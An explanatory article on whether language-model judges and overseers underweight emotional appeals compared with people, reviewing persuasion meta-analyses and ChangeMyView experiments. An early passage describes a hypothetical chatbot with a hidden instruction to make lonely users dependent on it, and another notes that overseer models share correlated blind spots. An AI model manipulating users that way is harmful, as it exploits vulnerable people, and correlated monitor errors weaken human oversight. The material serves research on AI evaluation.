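# Do AI judges discount emotional appeals that move people?

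## What are AI overseers, and what would it mean for them to discount emotion?

An AI overseer is a language model that evaluates, filters, monitors or rewards the output of another model. Developers use overseers because models now produce far more text than people could read, and human raters are slow and expensive. An overseer that works from a prompt and answers with a score, a choice or a decision is also called an AI judge.

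The practice is only a few years old. In an early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 picked the better of two chatbot answers. Its picks matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Many of the answers dealt with coding, maths or general knowledge.

Persuasive writing is a harder case because people respond partly to how a plea makes them feel. An AI judge might respond to the argument but give the feeling less weight than people do, so its verdicts would differ from theirs. The emotional discount is this shortfall in weight, measured against how the judge treats other kinds of appeal. An overseer with a large discount could let a message through as weak even though it changes many people's minds. It could also judge more fairly when sympathy should not affect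 the verdict.

### The three jobs

Overseers score texts or choose between them. In the general set-up described in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the model receives the item to evaluate with a context, usually a prompt template, and generates the evaluation. Following the template, the model might rate a news summary from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two summaries. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asked two chatbots what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot repeated itself about the money supply. The other explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs, and GPT-4 chose that answer for its relevance and clear examples.

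A second job is flagging harmful text. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. The chatbot, which has a hidden instruction to make its users dependent, offers to be the one place this person comes to. An overseer should flag that reply as manipulative, meaning that it influences the person by bypassing or impairing their capacity to reason, and let a supportive reply through.

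AI overseers also supply training labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a model receives a user's prompt, two candidate answers marked A and B, and a written principle, such as one about whether an answer encourages violence. The model picks the answer that is better and fits the principle more closely, and developers use many of these choices to train another model. Each label costs less than a cent, while a human label costs a dollar or more.

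These jobs overlap in practice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as judges, describes the same judges being used for evaluation, including safety evaluation, and for improving models through training. If one model underrates emotion, that bias could therefore affect a ranking, a filter and a training set at once. Adding a second overseer may not help much, since Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

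### Logos, ethos and pathos

Aristotle held that a speech persuades through the character of the speaker (ethos), the emotional state of the hearer (pathos) or the argument itself (logos), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) adapts these categories to sort online arguments. It defines logos as logical argument, evidence, statistics and causal reasoning; pathos as appeals to emotion, empathy or a sense of identification; and ethos as personal experience, professional expertise and references to authorities.

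Take an invented request for blood donors, written three ways:

- *Logos:* "The hospital uses forty units a day and has three days' stock left. Donations this week decide whether next week's operations go ahead."
- *Pathos:* "A girl of six is waiting for her operation tonight, and her father has not let go of her hand since morning."
- *Ethos:* "I have run this blood bank for twenty years, and I have never had to ask as urgently as I am asking now."

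All three are meant to get the same response from the reader, but they can overlap. The sentence about the girl also gives a reason to donate, since somebody needs the blood. Chen and colleagues' sample sentences for pathos include a warning that antibiotics will threaten the next generation, which is frightening but also a causal claim.

Unmixed emotional appeals are also rare. Chen and colleagues studied replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. About 41% of the replies used only logos (appeals to reason), and only 1% used only pathos (appeals to emotion). Most findings about "emotional appeals" in ordinary argument are about emotion mixed with other kinds of appeal.

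### Four abilities under one word

To say that a model discounts emotion could mean that emotional appeals do not move it, that it fails to predict that they will move other people, that it does not recognise them in a text, or that it judges them illegitimate. A fundraiser can predict which photograph will bring in donations without being moved by it. Aristotle drew part of this distinction when he defined rhetoric as the ability to see what is persuasive in a given case, which requires understanding an audience but not being persuaded oneself.

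A model is "moved" if an appeal changes its verdict, whether or not it feels anything. Chen and colleagues distinguished being moved from predicting whether someone else was moved by showing eight models the same exchanges under two prompts. One prompt gave the model the role of the original post's author and asked whether a reply had changed its view. The other gave it the role of an outside observer and asked whether the reply had changed the author's view. All eight models accepted fewer arguments as observers, so an experiment that asks a model only one of these questions does not answer the other. The gap was largest for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which, based on the study's error figures, accepted about 80% of replies as the author and about 20% as an observer. Its two sets of verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

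Recognizing manipulative strategies is also different from predicting how much people will change their beliefs. Shen and colleagues measured how far 1,035 people changed their beliefs while talking to a chatbot. Scores for manipulative strategies did not track the size of the change, but when models were asked to predict it directly, their predictions correlated with it at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 (1 would be a perfect match).

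*Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (Chen and Eger, 2026) tested both how well a model recognises an emotional appeal and how well it judges whether the appeal is legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini was fairly good at rating how strong an appeal was, with a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, but much worse at rating whether the appeal was justified in its context, at 0.31. The real gap is probably smaller, because about two thirds of the arguments in the strength test were written by models, with emotion added deliberately. On arguments written by people, the correlation for strength fell to 0.56. Human raters also agreed only weakly with one another about justification, which limits how closely any model could match their ratings.

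Judging whether an emotional appeal is legitimate is the ability people most easily confuse with being unemotional. An appeal to fear can be reasonable when there is good evidence of danger. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength, and raters gave the stronger appeal a lower justification score in only about a fifth of the pairs. Raters cared whether the emotion was socially acceptable and in proportion to the situation. By this human standard, an overseer that marked down every emotional sentence would be a poor judge of legitimacy, even if it looked rigorous.

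### Measuring the discount

Suppose people accept emotional arguments at a rate *h_p* and reasoned ones at a rate *h_l*, and a judge accepts them at rates *j_p* and *j_l*. The discount is a difference of differences:

D = (h_p − h_l) − (j_p − j_l)

The first bracket measures how much better or worse emotional arguments do than reasoned ones with people, and the second measures the same difference for the judge. D is positive when the judge gives emotion less relative weight than people do, and negative when it gives emotion more.

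Suppose people accept 40% of emotional arguments and 50% of reasoned ones. A judge that accepts 20% and 45% has D = (40 − 50) − (20 − 45) = 15 percentage points. A second judge that accepts 20% and 30% has D = (40 − 50) − (20 − 30) = 0. The second judge is only stricter overall, accepting 20 points fewer of both kinds of argument. Looking at emotional arguments alone would not distinguish the two judges, because both accept 20% of them where people accept 40%.

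The choice of scale matters. Rates can be compared in percentage points, by dividing the emotional rate by the reasoned rate, or by comparing odds, which is common in statistical models. Odds are the number of acceptances per rejection, and log-odds are their logarithm. On the ratio and odds scales, a judge shows a discount when its figure is lower than the one for people. The table adds a third invented judge that accepts hardly anything.

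| | Emotional | Reasoned | D (points) | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Judge with a discount | 20% | 45% | 15 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Strict judge | 20% | 30% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Very strict judge | 5% | 12% | −3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The strict judge shows no discount in points and a modest one by either ratio. The very strict judge leans slightly towards emotion in points, yet it accepts emotional arguments less than half as often as reasoned ones. The right scale depends on the question. Points suit a question about how many texts get through a filter, and ratios suit a question about relative chances. Two studies could disagree about a discount because they chose different scales, so a gap that appears on all three, like the first judge's, is safer to rely on.

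Another limitation of D is that it cancels general strictness but not other features of the texts that people and the judge weigh differently. Chen and colleagues found that people were more open to replies that brought in new vocabulary, while models were less open to them. If emotional replies happened to contain more new vocabulary, D would be positive even if the judge had not reacted to emotion at all. The cleanest experiments avoid this problem by changing only the emotional appeal.

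Their data also show what a real study needs to measure to use the formula. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 41.67% of the time and the models, in the author's role, 24.34% on average. That 17-point gap alone doesn't establish a discount, since it could also come from models that are strict across the board, but these models accepted about 50% of purely reasoned replies. With people, no mix of appeals did better than all three together, at 57.08%, so the human rate for purely reasoned replies cannot be higher than that. With these figures, the formula gives a D of at least 10 points. However, the emotional figure is based on only about sixty replies, and sampling error alone could move the human rate by a dozen points either way.

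### Which people should the judge match?

The formula does not imply that the people are right, and Aristotle thought that in court they often were not. In the *Rhetoric* (available in translation at the Internet Classics Archive), he compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He objected to speakers who stir up feeling to distract from the case, but he still counted emotion among the proper means of persuasion.

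In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. The defendant's likeability was legally irrelevant, but it swayed the judges. It did not sway GPT-4o or the law students who had taken part in the same experiment. GPT-4o therefore discounted sympathy compared with the judges, but this was what the law required. Posner and Saran do not settle whether this makes it the better judge, because legal scholars have long disagreed about how far good judging should go beyond the rules.

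The standard is reversed when an overseer must estimate how many readers a fundraising letter or a piece of propaganda will win over. It has to predict the effect of the emotion, even if the emotion is irrelevant to the merits, so any discount is an error. For a model that supplies training labels, the standard depends on its written principle. "Which answer is better supported?" and "which answer would people find more convincing?" require different treatment of the same emotional paragraph. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias and that AI labels are the opposite. A discount in a labelling model would not average out with more labels.

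Even when an overseer should match an audience's reactions, those reactions are hard to determine because readers often disagree. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compared human and model judgments of arguments, found that pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge's disagreement with one reader about a moving argument is therefore very weak evidence that the judge discounts emotion. The human rates in the formula have to be averages over many readers from the audience the overseer is supposed to match.

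## Do emotional appeals move people?

The discount formula starts from how people respond, so it matters whether emotional appeals work on people. If a tearful letter persuades nobody, a judge that rates it as weak is right. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on this, and meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, mostly find a small effect in the intended direction. But an appeal may change what people feel without changing their opinions or actions.

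### Fear and guilt

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. People who saw a frightening message moved further towards its recommendation than comparison groups did, by an average of *d* = 0.29. *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message was ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

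Fear appeals worked better when the message also assured people that they could take the recommended action, or that the action would protect them. They also worked better for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions people have to repeat, such as exercise. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, including when the message left out the assurance.

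These results are about the effect of frightening messages, which is not quite the same as the effect of fear. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people felt. Frightening messages also carry information. One breast cancer message gave the share of women who develop the disease and then told each reader that she was at risk too. That is alarming, but it is also a reason to get checked, and the average effect doesn't show how much is due to fear and how much to information.

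The evidence for guilt is weaker. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found an average effect of 0.19 on nearly the same scale, from 26 studies with 7,512 participants. That average mixes attitudes and behaviour with other outcomes, including how guilty people felt, so it is only a rough guide to persuasion. Blaming the reader did not help, according to Washington State University's summary of the same research, *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*. Guilt worked better when the problem seemed fixable and the message suggested an action. In the blood-donor example, "You walked past our van last week" would probably do worse than "An hour of your time on Thursday could help her."

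Making people feel guiltier does not reliably persuade them more. In *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (Turner and Rains, 2021), more intense appeals produced more guilt, with a correlation of 0.29, but the amount of guilt an appeal produced was unrelated to how well it persuaded.

This seems to conflict with *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016), which found that inducing guilt made people more likely to comply, with a correlation of 0.26 over 47 results. This may be because the outcomes differ, since a person who feels guilty may agree to a request as a way to make amends without changing their mind. That explanation is shaky, though, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* reported a correlation of 0.49 for attitudes and intentions. That figure comes from only eight studies and is so far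 above the others that it probably reflects the particulars of those studies more than the effect of guilt.

Appeals can also fail by making people angry at being pressured. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people resist persuasion, found that anger went with less persuasion (a correlation of −0.23). Campaigners often want to arouse a different kind of anger, directed at an injustice the message describes.

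### Stories, statistics and culture

Charities often tell one person's story instead of giving figures. Which works better depends on what the charity wants to change. In health communication, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, similarly found that stories in environmental messages raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while statistics changed attitudes only under some conditions.

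The average effect of a story can be very small. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.13. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not, and neither did stories that urged people to give something up. AI judges mostly read text, so a model that gives little weight to a written anecdote may be closer to human readers than one would expect.

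Stories are an imperfect test of emotion because they also explain what causes what. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) therefore excluded them. It compared emotional appeals with appeals to facts and beliefs in 133 samples, covering 29,338 people in 22 countries. Each participant saw only one kind of appeal. Emotional appeals were more persuasive in collectivistic societies, such as Japan and China, where people tend to see themselves in terms of their relationships with others. In individualistic societies, such as the United Kingdom and those of North America, the two kinds were about equally persuasive.

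In the psychological research, this comparison comes closest to measuring the first bracket of the discount formula, which is how much better emotional arguments do with people than reasoned ones. The bracket would be close to zero for a British audience and positive for a Japanese one. A judge that gave both kinds of appeal equal weight would therefore match British readers but discount emotion relative to Japanese readers.

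### Emotion and bad arguments

An emotional appeal might also work indirectly, by making the flaws in an argument harder to see. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* with 200 short arguments written by people. Each contained one of five fallacies, such as attacking the opponent or generalising from too few cases. Four language models added emotion to the arguments with loaded words, a vivid image or a personal story, which produced another 800 versions. With loaded words, for example, "People who don't like K-pop are racist" became "People who hate K-pop are racist". Three readers then judged each argument, naming any fallacy they saw, picking the emotion they felt most strongly and rating how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5.

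The researchers scored fallacy detection with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of a reader's answers that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the reader finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 arguments attack the opponent. A reader labels 30 arguments as attacks on the opponent and is right about 20 of them. Precision is 20/30, recall is 20/40 and F1 is 0.57. Labelling everything as a fallacy would give low precision, and labelling only the most obvious case would give low recall, so neither would produce a high F1. The study computed F1 for each category and averaged the results.

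Readers scored 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a reported relative fall of 14.5%, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the drop may not come from emotion. The researchers checked a sample of rewrites by eight models and found that 89% kept the original fallacy. They then picked the models and methods that preserved it best, but if some of the final rewrites also changed the fallacy, readers would have lost marks for reasonable answers.

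The emotional versions were hardly more convincing, with ratings only 0.04 standard deviations higher on average. The arguments were textbook fallacies, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible, so the experiment is weak evidence about how emotion affects a decent argument. Readers also reported no emotion about half the time, even though the models had added emotional language.

Convincingness varied with the emotion readers felt. Arguments that made them feel fear, sadness or enjoyment scored nearly 0.4 standard deviations above average, while those that aroused anger or disgust scored below arguments that aroused no emotion. Readers were worst at detecting fallacies when they felt fear, scoring 0.283, compared with 0.437 when they felt nothing and 0.528 when they felt enjoyment. Chen, Greschner and colleagues suggest that fear persuades by impairing scrutiny, while enjoyment leaves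 scrutiny intact but makes people more receptive. However, the emotions were not assigned at random, so readers who already found an argument convincing may have been more likely to be frightened by it. An earlier experiment by Chen and Eger, which did vary emotion, found no effect on convincingness in more than half of cases.

### Showing emotion and arousing it

A speaker's emotion may not move the audience. In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026) ran six preregistered experiments on how people react to strangers' emotions about climate change. Nearly 6,400 participants saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts in which someone expressed fear or sadness, or made a more neutral comment. Participants rated the emotional comments as less authentic and less appropriate than the more neutral ones, even when they agreed with the speaker politically.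 A visible sad face made this reaction stronger.

News coverage took this further than the findings support. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* presents the study as evidence that calm posts persuade better. But in the accompanying interview, Andrews says that participants were no less worried about climate change after seeing an emotional post. Showing emotion reduced the poster's credibility, which Aristotle called ethos, but the experiments do not establish that it reduced support for the cause. Andrews also says that making people emotional, as opposed to expressing one's own emotions, is a great way to get them to care about an issue.

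An AI judge that calls a tearful post insincere may therefore be reacting as people do. But it would be wrong to conclude that the post had no effect on readers' views on the climate.

### Facts in conversation with AI

Most of this research used fixed messages, whereas a chatbot can answer objections. In political conversations, a chatbot's success has depended mainly on how many facts it offers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. The researchers randomly varied the strategy in the model's prompt, and participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100.

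A prompt to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more movement.

The study did not test any strategy labeled an emotional appeal. The closest were storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. This suggests that a warm, personal approach is not generally the best way to change a political opinion. It does not show whether emotional appeals work, because a model can listen politely without arousing fear or pity.

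The advantage of facts also doesn't mean that people weighed the evidence carefully. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% of the time under the others. An appeal to reason can persuade by the number of claims it makes, even when some of them are false.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found the same pattern when AI competed with people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. On policy questions, models prompted to give information beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. In a further test, the researchers limited the models to about the same message length and writing speed as a debater. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models then did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

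However, the limit on message length left the models less room for warmth as well as facts. Participants' ratings of the models' arguments fell by about 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7. The human persuaders provide some separate evidence. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories with the people who were hardest to persuade.

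### Opinions and actions

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

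The donation experiment did not vary emotional appeals, although it seems an ideal setting for studying them. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants afterwards rated Claude higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion, but also for all six other persuasive techniques in the survey. The largest gap was for helping them make a concrete plan to give. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that people who felt convinced may simply have given high ratings on every technique. The result also does not show that emotion was unimportant, because facts about what a pound does for a child can be moving too.

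*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In its second experiment, 9,950 British adults talked to a model, and most conversations were about a real petition. The model used one of eight strategies. In the emotional one, it tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, descriptions of injustice and invitations to take someone else's point of view. In others, it gave facts about the issue, helped people plan when and how to act, or led them through a series of small commitments. Afterwards, people could sign the petition with their own name and email address.

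All eight strategies raised petition signing compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. Facts about the issue added the least, 16.2 percentage points, and a combination of all the techniques added the most, 23.7. Planning came second at 21.2 points and small commitments third at 20.6. The emotional strategy fell between facts and small commitments, so it beat facts by at most 4.4 points. These gains include the effect of discussing the petition at all, so emotion may account for only part of the emotional strategy's gain.

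Issue facts were among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting signatures. Across the eight strategies, the effect on support had almost no relation to the effect on signing. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a relation, but a separate experiment with 15 combinations of models and prompts gave the same result. Opinions changed most among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing increased most among those who already did.

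Comparisons between an AI judge and people therefore depend on which outcome is measured. A judge that correctly predicts which message will change opinions may be wrong about which one will get people to sign a petition. Neither prediction covers sharing, which none of these conversation experiments measured. Someone might share a post to amuse a friend or show loyalty to a group without believing it.

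The effects also faded over time. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

### When the premise holds

The evidence that emotional appeals work is strongest for messages that arouse a feeling in readers and give them something manageable to do about it. It is stronger for intentions and actions than for opinions, and stronger in some cultures than in others. The average effects are small, but across a large audience they can still mean many extra donations or signatures, which an overseer will miss if it expects emotional appeals to have no effect.

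The premise that emotional appeals move people is weakest for written arguments about policy, especially in individualistic countries and when the goal is to change an opinion. In those cases, an AI judge that rates factual arguments above emotional ones may match the audience's response. To test for a discount, researchers also have to ask the judge about the same outcome they measure in people, whether that is a changed opinion, a signature or a donation.

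## Do AI judges and people respond alike to the same arguments?

The most direct way to test whether models discount emotional appeals is to give them arguments that people have already judged. Chen and colleagues did this with replies from ChangeMyView and concluded that models give less weight to emotion than people do, and more weight to credibility. Their result for emotion comes from about 60 replies, though. When other researchers changed only the emotion in an argument, models and people responded in broadly similar ways on average.

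### Eight models and 6,032 replies

People who post an opinion on the forum ChangeMyView reply with a delta (Δ) to comments that change their view, fully or partly. The forum is unusually useful for research on persuasion because the person whose opinion was challenged records whether it changed.

Chen and colleagues started from 2,262 posts where a direct reply had earned a delta. They left out deltas that came only after further discussion, so each success reflected a single argument. They paired every successful reply with a random unsuccessful reply to the same post, which produced 3,016 pairs. The models judged the 6,032 replies one at a time, either in the role of the post's author or as an observer predicting the author's reaction.

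Failure labels are less certain than success labels in these data. A reply may count as a failure even if it started a conversation that eventually changed the author's mind, and an author may shift a little without awarding anything.

In the author's role, the models agreed only slightly with the real authors. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The formula for kappa is

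κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. Half the replies had earned a delta, so a judge that ignored the text would match the authors 50% of the time, however often it said yes. A kappa of 0.178 therefore means that GPT-5.5 gave the right answer about 59% of the time. GPT-4o-mini managed about 54%.

The models made errors at similar rates but in different directions. GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of all replies, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80%. Little of this difference was due to chance, since seven of the eight models gave mostly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the experiment. The models also agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548.

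Other people might not have predicted the deltas much better than the models did, so a low kappa does not by itself show that models judge arguments in an unusual way. The experiment did not test this, and the people who awarded the deltas had prior beliefs that no outside reader could see. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models argue legal cases before other models. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them (56%). However, the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, and neither graduate rated it lowest.

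### Purely emotional replies

Chen and colleagues had a ninth model, GPT-5.1, mark whether each reply appealed to logic (logos), emotion (pathos) or credibility (ethos). The main evidence for a discount is that replies with only pathos persuaded people 41.67% of the time, but persuaded the models, in the author's role, 24.34% of the time.

The human rate corresponds to 25 successes in 60 replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 29% to 54%. The pairing fixes the overall human success rate at 50%, so purely emotional replies also seem to have done worse than average with people, by about 8 points, although the interval includes 50%. These replies may therefore be weak with both people and models, and differ only in how weak they are with each.

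Calculating the discount, D, also requires the rate at which purely reasoned replies persuaded people. The 50% average limits that rate. Purely reasoned replies made up 41% of the total, and no mix of appeals did better with people than all three together, at 57.08%. Even if every other mix had done that well, purely reasoned replies would have needed a rate of about 40% to bring the average up to 50%. Combinations generally did better than single appeals, which implies that reason alone persuaded people no more than about 50% of the time.

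The models accepted 50.1% of purely reasoned replies when they were in the author's role. When they switched to the observer's role, their acceptance rate fell by 23.5 to 26.0 percentage points for replies that contained reasoning and by 13.9 to 19.7 points for other replies.

| | Purely emotional | Purely reasoned | D (points) | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 40–50% | | 0.84–1.03 | 0.72–1.06 |
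| Models as author | 24% | 50% | 18–27 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Models as observer | 5–10% | 24–27% | 6–23 | 0.17–0.43 | 0.13–0.37 |

The observer's role is closer to an overseer's job, because an overseer usually has to judge how a text will affect someone else. In that role, the models accepted purely emotional replies less than half as often as purely reasoned ones, while people accepted both at similar rates. The models' gap may be small in percentage points because they accepted few replies of any kind.

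The discount appears on all three scales, so sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice of scale. If the true human rate for purely emotional replies were 29%, D could be as low as 5 points for models in the author's role and could be negative for observers. Both ratios would still show a small discount. The models' rates come from the same 60 replies.

The observers' strictness may not mean they misjudged people, since most replies on the real forum earn no delta and the prompt did not tell the models that half of these had. But other models have also predicted deltas poorly. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had two Llama models read part of a discussion and estimate the probability that a delta would follow. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower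 is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The smaller model scored 0.282 and the larger one 0.312. Rescaling the estimates brought both scores to about 0.24, still slightly worse than the study's reference forecast. Given these models' poor predictions of persuasion on the forum in general, an error about emotional replies would not be surprising.

The 60 replies may also be mislabeled. GPT-5.1's labels closely matched a second model's, and they matched two human annotators' labels about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. But the annotators checked only 100 random replies, which would include about one purely emotional reply.

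More importantly, a reply counted as purely emotional only if GPT-5.1 detected no reasoning in it. Language models tend to agree with one another, so the eight judges may also have detected none, and some authors may have seen a good reason that the models missed. Suppose someone argues for strict limits on hospital visits, and a reply says only, "My mother died alone because of a rule like that." The reply implies, but doesn't state, an argument about the harm such a rule does. A model might reject the reply because it missed that argument, rather than because it gave too little weight to the emotion.

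### Emotion combined with other appeals

The gap reversed for replies that combined all three appeals. They persuaded people 57.08% of the time and the models, in the author's role, an average of 65.93% of the time. The human figure is much more reliable here because the group has more than 900 replies, which puts sampling error at about 3 points either way.

Replies that combined appeals to reason, emotion and credibility beat purely reasoned ones by about 16 points with models and by between 7 and 17 points with people. These results show little sign that models discount emotion when it comes with an argument. Models could still be discounting it if credibility made up the difference, since Chen and colleagues found that models were more receptive than people to combinations that included credibility.

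Replies that combined emotion and credibility without reasoning somewhat support that explanation. Models accepted 49.08% of them, twice their rate for emotion alone, while people accepted 42.86%, almost the same as their rate for emotion alone. If this pattern is real, an AI judge would accept an emotional plea far more readily when the writer also claims relevant experience. However, fewer than a hundred replies used this combination, so the human rate is again very uncertain.

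Length complicates all these comparisons. Longer replies did better with both people and models, and a reply that makes three kinds of appeal is probably longer than one that makes only one. Purely emotional replies may therefore seem weak partly because they are short.

### Do models prefer good arguments?

The features that predicted the models' verdicts were not mainly signs of good reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that models respond to the argument while people respond to the feeling. Chen and colleagues measured how nine features of the posts and replies related to acceptance, separately for people and for models in the author's role. They expressed each relationship as an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature went with more acceptance and below 1 if it went with less.

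| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| External links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Bullet points or other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

The clearest difference is that the models preferred replies that reused the original post's vocabulary. Reusing the poster's words doesn't make an argument good, and the best argument often raises something the poster had not considered, which would tend to require new words.

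The odds ratios for formatting were almost identical for people and models, although the paper's abstract also lists formatting among the models' preferences. The odds ratio was statistically significant only for models, probably because the model analysis pooled eight times as many verdicts.

In a supplementary analysis, Chen and colleagues also included scores for how arousing and how positive the wording was. Neither score predicted acceptance by people or by models. Because this analysis covers the whole sample rather than 60 replies, it counts against a broad aversion to emotional language. The scores are a crude measure of emotion, however, because a sad story can be told in plain words.

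The models may be discounting rapport more than emotion. They were less open to replies that said "we" and "our", which can signal that the writer is on the reader's side. Freeborn and colleagues analysed the same forum using ten categories of strategy and found that rapport matters to people. Conceding a point and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, with log-odds coefficients of +0.86 and +0.39. The coefficient for emotional appeals was indistinguishable from zero (+0.02), and the coefficient for logical reasoning was slightly negative (−0.16).

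These coefficients do not show that sincere emotional appeals fail, because the category also included personal attacks and rhetorical questions, and language models did most of the labelling. But they suggest why the definition of pathos matters. Chen, Chen and Li counted empathy as pathos, so some of the replies they classed as purely emotional may have persuaded people by showing understanding. If models gave little credit for that, they would appear to discount emotion. Neither study tested this explanation.

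### Changing only the emotion

Different replies vary in more than emotion, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. To isolate it, Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, rewrote the same argument with more or less emotion.

The researchers began with 250 pairs of English or German arguments from five datasets. Three of the datasets came from parliamentary debates, one from an online debate portal and one from a collection of arguments written for research. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but the researchers chose one that was likely to arouse emotion and one that was not. In a pair about a British bill against pet abduction, one speaker described dogs vanishing from gardens and their owners' trauma, while the other cited more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022.

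GPT-4o then toned down the emotional argument and added emotion to the other. Crowdworkers rated how well a sample of 50 rewrites matched the originals in content, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5. Readers compared the two original arguments, then compared them again with one or both rewritten.

Chen and Eger counted a case as positive if emotion made an argument more convincing. For example, a reader might find the story of the vanishing dogs more convincing than the statistics, but not after GPT-4o tones the story down. A case was negative if an argument became more convincing with less emotion or less convincing with more, and consistent if the ranking stayed the same.

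People's rankings stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often, at 18% of cases each. For the arguments written for research, which were in German and often needed factual support, emotion hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Averaged over the five datasets, which were the same size, emotion helped more often than it hurt by only about 2 points.

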